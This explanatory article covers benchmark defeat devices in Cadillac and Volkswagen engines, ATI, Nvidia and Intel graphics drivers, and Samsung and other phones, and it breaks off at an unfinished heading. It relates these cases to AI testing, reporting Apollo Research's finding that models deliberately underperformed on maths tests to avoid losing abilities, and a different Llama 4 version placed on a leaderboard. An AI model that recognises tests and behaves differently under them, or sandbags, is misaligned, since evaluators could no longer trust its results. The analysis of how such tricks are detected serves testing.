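# Benchmark defeat devices in graphics drivers, smartphones and Volkswagen diesel engines, and what they teach about testing AI models

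## How a product can treat a test differently from ordinary use

A defeat device is a part or program that makes a product do better in a test than it does in use. The term comes from vehicle emissions law and became widely known through Volkswagen. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of selling diesel cars whose engine software kept pollution low during laboratory tests and let it rise on the road. Graphics card makers had done something comparable with speed tests by 2001, and smartphone makers by 2013. The problem can arise in artificial intelligence when a developer submits one version of a model for testing and releases another, or when a model infers from its input that it is being tested.

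"Defeat device" is a legal term only for vehicles. US regulations apply it, with exceptions, to equipment that weakens emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, and European law has a close parallel. For a graphics card, a phone or an AI model, the term is an analogy and does not imply that anyone broke a law, though it does sound like an accusation. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) argued for extending the term to AI and counted its accusing tone as one of its advantages over a neutral word.

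### Why a fair test is easy to recognise

A test that compares products has to put them all through the same procedure, and outsiders have to be able to repeat it. Cars are therefore tested in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a test cycle, a fixed schedule of speed against time. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators standardise and publish these conditions so that an independent party can run the test openly and fairly. This means manufacturers also know exactly what the car will go through.

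eCFR's *Appendix I to Part 86*, part of the federal regulations, lists the speed for the US city test cycle at every second from 0 to 1,372. The car stands still through second 20, should be moving at 3.0 miles per hour at second 21 and 5.9 at second 22, and continues to follow the schedule for almost 23 minutes. EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* page offers the same schedule as a text file of about 12 kilobytes. The full certification test adds a ten-minute pause and a repeat of the first 505 seconds, which brings the driving to 1,877 seconds and 11.04 miles. DieselNet's *FTP-75* gives the required starting temperature as 20 to 30°C.

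Hardly any real journey follows that trace for long, so a program that only tracks elapsed time and distance can tell fairly soon that a car is on an ordinary trip. Software can also use steering to detect a laboratory test, because nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer. From 2009, Volkswagen's software checked the angle of the steering wheel as well.

Software tests are even easier to recognise, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks whose score people use to compare products) is usually a program with a known name and code. The Finnish company Futuremark sold 3DMark, one of the best-known benchmarks for graphics cards. According to Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), every version of Nvidia's software that detected 3DMark03 was, as far as Futuremark knew, released after the benchmark. In most cases, a change as small as swapping two registers (numbered storage slots used by the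 code) was enough to stop the detection.

Keeping a test secret would make it harder for a product to recognize, but then outsiders couldn't check the method or repeat the result. A compromise is to publish what the test does but hide the name it runs under. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, reported that their review site, AnandTech, had given, or was giving, its phone benchmarks non-public names. This works only against a product that recognizes the test by its name.

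### Test recognition, switch and gap

The cases share a three-part structure. In test recognition, a product infers from a name, a pattern or its surroundings that it is being tested. The switch is the change in behaviour that this inference triggers. The gap is the resulting difference between the test and ordinary use. Ferrara calls these parts discriminator, swap and gap, while Contag and colleagues divide the mechanism itself into "monitor" and "modify".

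The way a product recognizes a test can be crude, as an early case in cars shows. Cadillacs that General Motors built from 1991 to 1995 had software that checked whether the air conditioning was on. Emissions tests at the time were run with it off, so when it was on, the car could not be in a test, and the software fed the engine a richer mixture of fuel and air. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

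The Cadillac software would have treated any trip with the air conditioning off as a possible test, which includes a good deal of ordinary driving. This did the manufacturer little harm. Contag and colleagues point out that the recognition can be imprecise as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving, since that would make the car fail, while the opposite mistake only reduces performance a little on the road. Volkswagen's software therefore ran in test mode by default and left it only when it detected signs that the car was not being tested. In most of the graphics and phone cases, ordinary behaviour is the default, and a short list of names or code fragments triggers the special treatment.

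A product can recognize a program and change its behavior without inflating a test score, so whether the score differs from ordinary performance, and in which direction, matters as much as the mechanism. John Carmack, the lead programmer of the game Quake III, noted in a 2001 statement on Slashdot that graphics software sometimes has to guess which program is running to work around that program's bugs. Klug and Shimpi (2013) recall in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* that some card makers lowered their own test results by slowing their cards when they detected FurMark, a stress test that draws far more power than a normal game and could damage a card without thermal protection.

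The gap can be written as a subtraction:

gap = result in the test − result for the same work in ordinary use

A hypothetical phone scores 1,100 points on a benchmark app and, under the same conditions, 1,000 on a copy of the app that differs only in name. The 100-point gap is 10% of the ordinary score (1,000) or 9.1% of the test score (1,100), so it is worth checking which one a source uses. Futuremark reported that an Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 points to 4,679 once the software could no longer recognise the benchmark, and called this a drop of 24.1%. The 1,127-point difference is 24.1% of the lower score, but people normally measure a drop from the original score, which gives 19.4%.

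For pollution, a negative gap favours the manufacturer, because lower emissions are better. If a hypothetical car emits 50 milligrams of NOx (nitrogen oxides) per kilometre on the dynamometer and 500 when it drives the same schedule on a track, the gap is −450 milligrams per kilometre. The best-known figure from the Volkswagen case, emissions of up to 40 times the allowed level, compares road emissions with the legal limit rather than with the car's test result, which can be well below the limit or just under it.

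The hard part of applying the definition is deciding what counts as "the same work". A car on a real road meets hills, wind and cold, so even one without a defeat device would pollute more there than in the laboratory. In software, too, the work can differ unintentionally. When Shimpi and Klug ran one processor test on a Samsung phone under a recognised and an unrecognised name, the recognised version scored 4.4% higher, but they warned that part of the difference came from how the two apps had been compiled.

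An altered-test check changes the features of a test that a product could recognise but leaves the work the same. Testers also run the altered test on a control product that is not under suspicion. If only the suspect product's result changes, the alteration probably did not change the work. A commenter on Slashdot (2001) explained the reasoning behind such a check in the case of ATI, a rival of Nvidia, arguing that if ATI had really sped up the functions that Quake III uses most, renaming the program file from "quake" to "quack" would make no difference.

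AI models fit the structure less well, because a developer who submits a special version to a test already knows where it is going, so the model doesn't need to recognise the test. Ferrara still counts this as a defeat device and treats the routing of test questions to the special version as the trigger. That is defensible if "the product" means everything the developer supplies, but applying it to the model alone is a stretch.

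### What the tests measure, and what a good result costs

Switching a product's behavior during a test benefits the maker only if the behavior that produces a good result has drawbacks in ordinary use, or if the maker can take a shortcut that the test will not reveal. The drawbacks differ from field to field.

A graphics card computes the images a computer displays. Its driver, software supplied by the chip maker, turns a program's drawing commands into instructions for the card. Reviewers measure frame rate, the number of images the card completes per second, and image quality, how closely the picture matches the program's commands. A driver that does less work on each image can deliver more images, so frame rates are comparable only at similar quality. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended such trade-offs as an ordinary part of designing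 a card, arguing that the card and its driver are one package. These trade-offs could affect comparisons because competing cards were close in speed. After ATI corrected its driver, Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found image quality identical to that of Nvidia's GeForce3 and speeds less than 4% apart in Quake III.

3DMark is a synthetic benchmark, which draws scenes made for measurement and which nobody plays. Quake III Arena is a real game that reviewers also used as a benchmark, and the hardware site HardOCP, which Smith quoted on Linux.com, called it the de facto 3D benchmark of its day. The difference affects how one judges a driver that recognises the program, because extra speed in Quake III may help the people who play it, while extra speed in 3DMark doesn't help any players. Futuremark, defending its own product, added that a game shows only how a card runs that game, that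 games often give different cards different work, and that cheating in games is harder to prove without the developer's help. Its point about equal work is still a good one, although a buyer who wants to play Quake III may reasonably care more about how a card runs that game.

Heat and battery charge limit how fast a phone's chips can run. A chip's clock frequency is the number of steps it performs per second, given here in megahertz (MHz), or millions of steps per second. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, explain that a higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage and that power rises with the square of the voltage. Power is also roughly proportional to frequency. The graphics chip of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran at 480 MHz in games and 532 MHz in certain benchmarks, an increase of 10.8%. If that took 5% more voltage (an assumed figure), the chip would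 draw about 22% more power. A phone can sustain this for the length of a benchmark, but over an hour of play it would get hot and drain its battery.

Diesel cars face a chain of trade-offs over NOx, because each method of reducing it costs something else. Contag and colleagues describe the main ones:

- Exhaust gas recirculation feeds exhaust back into the engine. It cuts NOx and produces more soot, which collects in a particulate filter. A filling filter resists the flow of exhaust and loads the engine, and roughly every 500 kilometres the soot has to be burned off.
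- A storage catalyst traps NOx but fills up within 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to run on a rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it, which uses more fuel and makes more soot.
- Selective catalytic reduction injects urea into the exhaust. It works better than a storage catalyst, but the system is more complicated and someone has to refill the tank.

Filter life seems to have been a particular concern for Volkswagen. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the company's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, though it was required to last 120,000. Software that runs the emission controls fully only during a test makes the filter last longer, saves fuel or urea, and lets the engine perform better in ordinary use.

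An AI language model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Two models can share a name but have different weights, and a user who sees only the answers has no simple way to tell. Developers report scores on benchmarks, usually sets of questions with a marking rule, and compete on public rankings called leaderboards. On one leaderboard, LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta's "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" briefly ranked second there in April 2025, but Ferrara recounts that the Llama 4 Maverick Meta released was a different model. The drawback of releasing the special version is less obvious than heat or soot, but a version tuned to please voters may be less useful at other tasks.

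People ask a language model almost anything, so "the same work" is also harder to define for a model than for a car or a phone. A model can also do worse on a test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2024 that some models deliberately did badly on mathematics tests when a high score would have led to the removal of their abilities. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is known as sandbagging.

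### The cases at a glance

The year is the one in which the case became public, except for the Cadillacs, where it is the period of use.

| Year | Product | What it recognised | What it changed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–95 | General Motors Cadillacs | Air conditioning on, so no test under way | Richer fuel mixture, more carbon monoxide | US authorities |
| 2001 | ATI Radeon 8500 graphics card | The name of Quake III | Lower image quality for a higher frame rate | HardOCP |
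| 2003 | Nvidia GeForce FX graphics cards | The loading screen and pieces of code in 3DMark03 | Skipped or replaced drawing work | Members of Futuremark's beta programme, ExtremeTech and Beyond3D; Futuremark confirmed it |
| 2013 | Samsung Galaxy S4 | Certain benchmark apps | Higher graphics frequency; processor held at a high frequency | A user of the Beyond3D forum; Klug and Shimpi confirmed it |
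| 2013 | Phones and tablets from Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung | Certain benchmark apps | Processor at maximum frequency from the start | Shimpi and Klug |
| 2015 | Volkswagen diesel cars | Time and distance driven; later also steering angle | Weaker NOx control outside the test | West Virginia University, in road tests |
| 2017 | Fiat 500X diesel | Elapsed time | Weaker emission control outside the test | Contag and colleagues, in the engine software |
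| 2024 | Several AI language models | Cues that a high score would have consequences | Lower scores in mathematics | Apollo Research |
| 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Nothing; Meta chose what to submit | A different version answered on the leaderboard | LMArena acknowledged it within days |

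## Graphics drivers that recognised 3DMark and Quake

### ATI and Quake III, 2001

ATI launched the Radeon 8500 in mid-October 2001 to compete with Nvidia's fastest card, the GeForce3 Ti 500. The Radeon did well when reviewers ran Quake III Arena on both cards. In *Radeon 8500 vs. Ti500*, Weinand put it narrowly ahead of the GeForce3 but warned that ATI's driver lowered the image quality in this game.

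HardOCP discovered the trick by renaming the game. A small program, quackifier, changed every "Quake" in the program file to "Quack" and saved the result as a new program, Quack3. *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (alrz1, 2001), posted on Slashdot on 24 October, reported that Quack3 ran about 15% slower than the original on the same computer with the same driver. The game therefore ran about 18% faster when its file contained the word "Quake" (100 ÷ 85 = 1.18).

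In a follow-up reported in Shacknews' *ATI & Ducks*, HardOCP found that the driver searched for the letters "uake". The first letter may have been left out so that the search would match both "Quake" and "quake". Carmack also treated the name check as fact in his Slashdot statement about driver optimisations.

One reader of the Slashdot summary suspected that the renaming had damaged the game and wanted to see Quack3 run on an Nvidia card, which would have served as a control. The renaming probably didn't damage the game, because the renamed version looked better than the original.

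The difference was in the textures. A texture is an image that the card stretches over a surface, such as the bricks on a wall. Games store each texture in several sizes, known as MIP maps, so that the card can use a small copy for a distant wall and the full-size one for a wall nearby. Each copy has half the width and height of the one before, and so a quarter of the data. If a driver switches to the smaller copy too early, the card has less data to fetch, but nearby surfaces look blurred.

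Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* attributed the extra speed to undocumented changes in how version 7191 of the driver handled MIP maps, but didn't say which of these texture copies the driver used. The Register guessed instead that the driver compressed textures more heavily. Tom's Hardware thought the image was visibly worse, while The Register could clearly see the difference only after enlarging a screenshot to four times its size.

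Players who wanted more speed could already lower the texture quality in the game's menu. When a player or reviewer chose the highest setting, ATI's driver delivered lower quality, and ATI had told nobody.

ATI said the blur came from a bug that made the driver misread the position of Quake III's texture quality slider. This is hard to reconcile with the renaming test, because the renamed copy, Quack3, has the same slider and the driver read it correctly. A bug in code that ran only for Quake III would fit both ATI's explanation and the test result. In that case the blur could have been an accident, but the name check would still have been deliberate.

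On 14 November, three weeks after the Slashdot summary, ATI released a corrected driver as a beta. AnandTech measured 209 frames per second on the Radeon and 217 on the GeForce3 Ti 500, and judged the image quality identical, although one of its Quake III screenshots still showed a blotchy sky on the Radeon. ATI told the site that its speed-ups for the Quake III engine now worked in all the games that shared that underlying code. In the multiplayer test of Wolfenstein, which used the engine, the Radeon was 6.7% faster than the GeForce3 at the highest resolution and about 3% slower at a lower one.

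In *RADEON 8500*, Weinand greyed out the old driver's Quake III scores because they were no longer comparable, and found the two cards practically level with the new driver. So the name check had turned a near tie into a narrow win for ATI in the game that almost every reviewer used.

### The eight detections in Nvidia's drivers, 2003

Nvidia had quit Futuremark's beta programme earlier in 2003 and accused 3DMark03 of deliberate bias against its cards. The programme's members paid a fee for a developer version of 3DMark03 with extra tools, and some noticed that parts of the tests looked strange on Nvidia's cards. Futuremark investigated and published its audit on 23 May 2003, listing eight detections in driver versions 43.51 and 44.03.

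A graphics card composes each image in the back buffer, memory the viewer does not see, and displays the image when it is complete. Before each new image, the program normally has the card clear the back buffer to erase the old image. The program then sends the scene to the card as many triangles. A vertex shader, a small program that runs on the card, calculates where the corners of each triangle belong on the screen, and a pixel shader, another such program, calculates the colour of each dot. 3DMark03 tested cards with four game-like scenes, called game tests, and several feature tests that each measured a single ability.

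After three of the detections, the driver ignored some or all of the commands to clear the back buffer. This saves work and does no visible harm indoors, where walls fill the screen and cover the old image. In outer space, the card draws nothing between the stars, so the old stars remain as smears. Game test 2 has scenes both inside and outside a spaceship. Nvidia's driver recognised one of the test's vertex shaders and then followed stored instructions to clear the buffer only when the benchmark's own camera showed space. The other two triggers were the loading screen and a vertex shader in game test 3. When Futuremark drew the loading screen in a different way, the driver seemed to miss it and cleared the buffer as instructed.

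In game test 4, an outdoor landscape, the driver recognised the sky's vertex shader and added two fixed clipping planes. A clipping plane is an imaginary flat sheet through the scene, and the card discards everything on one side of it. These two cut off the sky just beyond what the benchmark's camera would show. Graphics software legitimately skips things that are out of view, but it normally has to work out what those are as the camera moves, whereas these planes were set in advance for the benchmark's particular camera path.

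The driver also recognised the pixel shaders for the water and the sky in game test 4. It appeared to replace Futuremark's code with faster code that Nvidia had stored in the driver. On some systems, the new water shader more than doubled the frame rate early in the test. Futuremark compared the picture with those from other makers' cards and from the DirectX reference rasteriser, a program that draws a scene strictly by the rules of the graphics interface 3DMark03 used. Nvidia's picture was similar but not identical.

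Futuremark could measure the effect of the remaining two detections but did not explain it. One involved a vertex shader in game test 1, and the other covered the shaders in the feature tests. The result for one pixel shader test fell by more than half once the driver could no longer recognise the test.

### Why a free camera and a register swap exposed them

3DMark03's camera follows the same path on every run, so anyone who studies the path can know in advance what the viewer will see. Both the clipping planes and the timed buffer clears in game test 2 depended on that knowledge.

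The developer version had a free camera that testers could steer while the test ran. When they looked up in game test 4, they saw the sky end abruptly. When they kept the camera outside the spaceship throughout game test 2, the smearing of the stars switched on and off in time with the benchmark's own camera, even though they were looking somewhere else. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident.

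A free camera is less useful for detecting a replaced shader, because water that looks nearly right from one angle will look nearly right from any other. Futuremark countered shader replacement by changing the code of its own shaders without changing their output. Shaders keep their working values in numbered registers. Suppose a shader loads a brightness into register 0 and a colour into register 1, then multiplies them. If the programmer swaps the two register numbers throughout, the shader produces the same pixel, but a driver that looks for an exact copy of the old code finds no match and runs the shader as written.

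As with the renamed Quake III, a loss of speed after such a change suggests that the driver recognised this particular code. Futuremark wrote that it had taken great care to ensure that its changes did not themselves affect the picture or the performance. It also ran the altered benchmark on competitors' cards, whose scores fell by no more than the 3% it allowed for measurement error.

The audit's main figures come from a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra with driver 44.03. The card scored 5,806 points on the original benchmark, build 320, and 4,679 on the altered one, build 330, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark gave the difference as 24.1%, calculated as a percentage of the lower score.

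The overall score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro, one of the control products, fell by 1.9%, which is within the margin of error, so the total alone would not have raised suspicion. But nearly all of the difference came from game test 4, where the result changed by 8.2%, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had recognised that test as well. By these figures, game test 4 supplied about 23% of the total score (1.9 ÷ 8.2), so a fairly large change in that test had little effect on the total.

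### The patch, the retraction and the next driver

ATI admitted within days that its driver recognised the water and sky shaders in game test 4 and reordered their instructions to suit its chip. In The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, company spokesman Chris Evenden said that the results were mathematically identical to Futuremark's and the picture was unchanged. If so, no screenshot could have revealed the change, and only the altered code did. Evenden defended the practice as realistic tuning but promised that ATI would remove the optimisation by the next release, because people could use it to question benchmark results.

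Futuremark released build 330 as a public patch. It told reviewers to use the patch with the drivers it had checked, and admitted that makers might release new drivers that cheated in build 330 too. The patch had the same weakness as the version it replaced, because its code was now public and drivers could recognise it just as easily.

In June 2003, after detailed discussions with Nvidia, Futuremark said in a joint statement with the company that it considered the driver's design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". The Register's *FutureMark* quoted the statement. A month earlier, Futuremark had insisted that such optimisations and cheats were totally different.

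The argument behind the change was about numerical precision. ATI's best chip calculated shaders with 24-bit numbers. Nvidia's could use 32-bit numbers, 16-bit numbers or a 12-bit integer format. Using fewer bits is generally faster but less accurate. A benchmark that gives every card the same shader may not suit a chip designed to mix these formats, so Nvidia could describe its replacement shaders as a translation for its own hardware. Futuremark said it would consider whether future benchmarks needed separate code for each manufacturer.

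This argument is reasonable for some of the replaced shaders. It does not justify the clipping planes or the skipped buffer clears, because no choice of precision requires cutting off the sky just outside the camera's view. The statement, as The Register reported it, also did not dispute any of Futuremark's measurements.

Futuremark also had commercial reasons to settle. Hardware makers' membership fees helped fund the development of 3DMark, and Nvidia was one of the largest makers. The Register thought Futuremark had already tacitly admitted that it could not risk antagonising Nvidia, and suspected that lawyers on both sides had won concessions. Nvidia seemed to have dropped its accusation of deliberate bias. The retraction is therefore poor evidence that the original findings were wrong.

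Nvidia's scores soon recovered. Tom's Hardware tested driver 45.23 and reported that the optimisations disabled by build 330 were active again. These are its results for the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, with the percentage changes worked out from them:

| Test | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +20.9% |
| Game test 1 | 160.1 | 169.7 | +6.0% |
| Game test 2 | 37.6 | 42.5 | +13.0% |
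| Game test 3 | 30.5 | 33.9 | +11.1% |
| Game test 4 | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77.5% |
| Pixel shader 2.0 | 19.4 | 47.7 | +145.9% |
| Fill rate, several textures | 3,181 | 3,180 | 0.0% |

The new total was within 2% of the 5,806 points that Futuremark had measured on a different computer before the patch. The biggest gains came in game test 4 and the pixel shader test, where the audit had found some of the largest effects. Fill rate, the speed at which the card can write pixels to the screen, did not change. An older Nvidia card, the GeForce4 Ti 4800, gained only 2.4%.

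These figures do not prove that the driver recognised the benchmark, because a real improvement in how it handled shaders on the newer FX chips could produce much the same pattern. Another set of tests does point towards recognition. In *ATi & nVidia in driver "optimizations" race*, Leonidas (2003) used scripts from the site Digit-Life to remove application-specific optimisations from a driver. Nvidia's scores then fell clearly in 3DMark03 build 330 and in the game Unreal Tournament 2003. Leonidas concluded that Futuremark had not found all of Nvidia's optimisations and had apparently missed those for the older 3DMark2001 altogether.

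Leonidas listed driver 44.03 among those affected. If that is right, build 330 left some of the special treatment in place, and even the score of 4,679 in Futuremark's audit was too high. But Leonidas acknowledged that the scripts might also remove legitimate optimisations, and that some of the article's conclusions depended on the scripts working as intended.

### Intel and 3DMark Vantage, 2009

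Six years later, changing a file name was still enough to reveal that a driver recognised a benchmark. The hardware site the Tech Report examined Intel's driver for Windows 7 in *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations* (2009). The tip came indirectly from Intel's competitor AMD, which had bought ATI in 2006. Linux Today quoted the site as saying it had learned that AMD had notified Futuremark about the driver.

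The Tech Report tested Intel's G41, a chipset with built-in graphics for inexpensive computers. The site ran 3DMark Vantage normally, then renamed the program from "3DMarkVantage.exe" to "3DMarkVintage.exe" and ran it again. Under the original name, the overall score was 37% higher and the graphics score was 46% higher, but the processor score was nearly 10% lower. The overall score was 2,931 when the driver recognised the program and 2,132 when it didn't, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Intel IGPs Use Murky Optimisations for 3DMark Vantage*.

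Intel's driver moved some of the work from the graphics chip to the computer's main processor, without skipping any drawing or reducing image quality. TechPowerUp (2009) described a log in which processor activity differed sharply between the two runs during the graphics tests but stayed much the same during the processor tests. Intel said the driver was designed to hand over some of the geometry work when the graphics chip could not keep up.

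The driver did this for a list of named programs, including games such as Crysis Warhead, Call of Juarez and Company of Heroes. When the Tech Report renamed Crysis Warhead to "Crisis.exe", its performance changed in a similar way. Players of the listed games therefore benefited, unlike owners of Nvidia cards whose driver added clipping planes for 3DMark03. Techgage's *Is Intel cheating for higher 3DMark scores* considered it fair to use an idle processor this way, but objected that the driver listed 3DMark Vantage by name instead of applying the method generally. People use a benchmark to predict how a card will run many games, including those the driver doesn't list.

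A comparison with AMD's 785G chipset showed how misleading Intel's inflated score was. The AMD system scored 2,161 in 3DMark Vantage, which put the G41 about 36% ahead. But in Crysis Warhead, the AMD system ran at 30 frames per second, twice as fast as the G41 even with Intel's optimisation switched on. The benchmark was a poor guide to performance in this game even without the inflation, since the two systems scored almost the same when Intel's driver didn't recognise 3DMark.

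### Approval rules and sanctions

By the time of the Intel case, Futuremark had a written policy for approving drivers. A driver could detect the launch of 3DMark Vantage in order to set up a computer with several graphics chips. Otherwise, it could not detect the program and then change the quality settings or any part of the benchmark's workload. The policy also banned optimisations based on data gathered from that workload.

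These rules were much closer to Futuremark's audit of May 2003 than to its statement of June 2003. They would plainly have excluded Nvidia's clipping planes, which someone could only have placed after studying the camera's path. They would probably also have excluded ATI's reordered shaders, even if the picture was identical. TechPowerUp thought Intel had broken the rules, but noted that the wording was somewhat ambiguous. Intel could have argued that it changed which chip did the work without changing the workload.

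TechPowerUp reported that Futuremark's approved list did not include this driver or any other Intel driver for Windows 7, so Futuremark had no approval to withdraw. The AMD system in the comparison used an approved driver. Techgage thought that Futuremark might now refuse to approve Intel's driver. A refusal could make a score less useful for publicity, but it would not stop Intel from supplying the driver to customers.

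The sanctions in all three cases came from reviewers, competitors and Futuremark. ATI withdrew its change in 2001 after several weeks of criticism, and promised to do the same in 2003. Nvidia faced a damaging public report and lower scores on the patched benchmark, but the report's publisher retracted the accusation within weeks and a later driver restored the scores. The cases also made reviewers' work harder. Leonidas no longer knew which benchmarks to trust when comparing new cards, and Tom's Hardware left its readers to decide whether 3DMark03 was still meaningful.

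No fine, recall, regulatory investigation or court case appears in coverage of ATI, Nvidia or Intel from the time. A complaint could have gone unreported, but the only lawyers The Register mentioned were those it suspected of negotiating the June 2003 statement.

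## Smartphones that ran faster for benchmark apps

In 2003, Nvidia's driver gained speed in 3DMark03 by skipping or replacing drawing work. The phones that AnandTech examined ten years later did all of the benchmark's work, but their makers had set the chips to run faster, or stay at a high speed for longer, than they did for other apps. Because the picture is correct, a tester has to detect this by watching the chip's frequency or by comparing the benchmark's scores under its original name and a different one.

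A phone constantly raises and lowers the frequency and voltage of its chips to suit the load. A manufacturer can favour a benchmark by running it at a frequency that other apps never get. The manufacturer can also hold the chip at a high frequency that any app could reach, so that the benchmark loses no time while the chip speeds up.

### The Galaxy S4, July 2013

In July 2013, AndreiF, a user of the Beyond3D forum, alleged that the version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 with the company's own Exynos 5 Octa chip allowed its graphics processor to run at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks but limited it to 480 MHz in everything else.

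Klug and Shimpi could check this easily because anyone could read the phone's current graphics frequency by connecting a computer and typing a short command. They repeated the command while running different apps. The graphics processor stayed at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but ran at 532 MHz in three benchmarks, GLBenchmark 2.5.1, AnTuTu and Quadrant.

Kishonti, the company behind GLBenchmark, had by then released a newer version called GFXBench 2.7.0. Kishonti confirmed that the low-level tests in the two versions were identical, but the phone's GPU ran at only 480 MHz in the newer one. Over five runs of a test that counts triangles, the phone averaged 43.2 million triangles per second in the old version and 37.9 million in the new one. The old version's result was 13.9% higher, slightly more than the 10.8% higher frequency alone would explain.

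The main processor's speed also depended on which benchmark was open. The processor had four fast cores (units that can each run a program) and four slower ones that used less power. With GLBenchmark 2.5.1 open, the fast cores never dropped below 1,200 MHz, even while the benchmark was idle at its menu. With GFXBench 2.7.0, the phone switched to the slower cores at no more than 500 MHz. Versions of the S4 with a Qualcomm chip turned on every core at maximum frequency as soon as certain benchmarks opened. Other apps could reach these processor speeds when they needed them, but no game got the 532 MHz graphics setting.

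Klug and Shimpi then found the software responsible, an app named TwDVFSApp. Its text included the word "BenchmarkBooster" and the names of Quadrant, AnTuTu, Benchmark Pi and the free version of Linpack. When a user opened an affected benchmark, the setting "boost_mode" changed from 0 to 1, then changed back when the benchmark closed. The list of names makes it very unlikely that this was an accident. GLBenchmark was not on the list but got similar treatment, so the names were probably only part of the mechanism.

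### Samsung's explanation

Samsung replied on its blog the day after AnandTech's article. It said that 533 MHz was the phone's normal maximum, and that the phone lowered it to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload it during long full-screen use. The higher limit applied to Samsung's browser, photo gallery, camera and video player, and to "certain benchmarking apps". Samsung denied trying to improve benchmark results.

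Shimpi and Klug tested the apps that Samsung had named. The browser, gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz, even when the browser drew an aquarium of 500 fish. The camera reached 532 MHz only when they switched rapidly between its live filters, and for no more than a second at a time. None of these apps turned on "boost_mode". Shimpi and Klug inferred that this mode raised the phone's heat limits, which let a benchmark hold 532 MHz throughout while the camera fell back to 480 MHz. They also pointed out that both versions of Kishonti's benchmark filled the screen, so full-screen use could not explain why the phone treated them differently.

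They accepted Samsung's reason for holding games to the lower frequency, but they wanted the company either to stop giving benchmarks special treatment or to let users switch it on for every app.

Klug and Shimpi had written that Samsung never publicly claimed a maximum graphics frequency for this chip. A commenter on Slashdot's *Samsung Caught Boosting Galaxy S4 Benchmarks* disagreed, citing Samsung's flyer for the Exynos 5 Octa, which listed 533 MHz. If the commenter was right, Samsung was not running the chip beyond its rating, but a buyer who had read the flyer would have had some reason to expect 533 MHz in games.

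### The October survey and the renamed Note 3 tests

After the S4 article, AnandTech looked for the same processor behaviour in other devices. Shimpi and Klug published the results in October 2013. They counted a device as cheating in a benchmark if it recognised the app and immediately ran its processor at maximum frequency with all cores on.

| Device | Maker of the chip | Benchmarks favoured |
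|---|---|---|
| Asus Padfone Infinity | Qualcomm | AnTuTu, Vellamo |
| HTC One and One mini | Qualcomm | 3DMark, AnTuTu, GFXBench 2.7, Vellamo |
| LG G2 | Qualcomm | AnTuTu, Vellamo |
| Samsung Galaxy S4 | Qualcomm | AnTuTu, AndEBench, Vellamo |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | Qualcomm | 3DMark, AnTuTu, AndEBench, Basemark X, Geekbench 3, Vellamo |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 10.1 (2014) | Samsung | 3DMark, AnTuTu, AndEBench, Basemark X, Geekbench 3, Vellamo |
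| Samsung Galaxy Tab 3 10.1 | Intel | AnTuTu, AndEBench |
| Motorola Moto X | Qualcomm | None |
| Motorola RAZR i | Intel | None |
| Google Nexus 4 and Nexus 7 | Qualcomm | None |
| Nvidia Shield | Nvidia | None |

Eight of the 13 devices favoured at least one benchmark, and all eight favoured AnTuTu. AnandTech knew of offending devices from every maker it worked with except Apple and Motorola, and it could not rule out older Motorola phones. The table lists GFXBench 2.7 as a target for both HTC phones, but the article describes it as untouched.

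Qualcomm and Intel chips were each used both in devices that sped up for benchmarks and in devices that did not, so the chip alone did not determine the behaviour. Shimpi and Klug held the phone makers responsible and knew that Intel opposed the practice internally. They assumed that Qualcomm did too, though neither chipmaker had publicly criticised its customers. The Nexus devices did not speed up for benchmarks because they ran Google's standard Android, which gave those apps no special treatment. This was part of the reason the Nexus 4 had looked slow in AnandTech's review.

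Shimpi and Klug measured the gain on the Galaxy Note 3 by comparing the graphics benchmark Basemark X with a renamed copy, as HardOCP had done with Quake III. Under its real name, the benchmark ran 3.3% faster when it drew to the screen (16.0 frames per second against 15.5) and 10% faster when it drew images without displaying them (13.5 against 12.3). They could attribute the 3.3% gain to the faster processor, but not the 10% gain. A renamed copy of GFXBench scored about the same as the original, which is consistent with the table, since it shows no special treatment of that app on the Note 3.

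For processor tests, they estimated the gain at 0 to 5%. Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) reported gains of up to 20% on some Samsung phones. The length of the tasks may partly explain the difference. A phone's processor takes a moment to reach full speed, and AnandTech's frequency graph of the S4 showed that the favoured benchmark gained mainly by skipping this delay. The delay has little effect on a long task, but it could recur throughout a benchmark made of many tiny tasks. Each result therefore applies only to the benchmark that produced it.

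The Note 3 may not have needed special treatment to score well. It ran GFXBench 13% faster than Asus's Padfone Infinity, which used the same Qualcomm chip model, and neither phone gave that benchmark special treatment. Differences in drivers and graphics memory could account for some of that lead.

### OnePlus, Huawei and MediaTek

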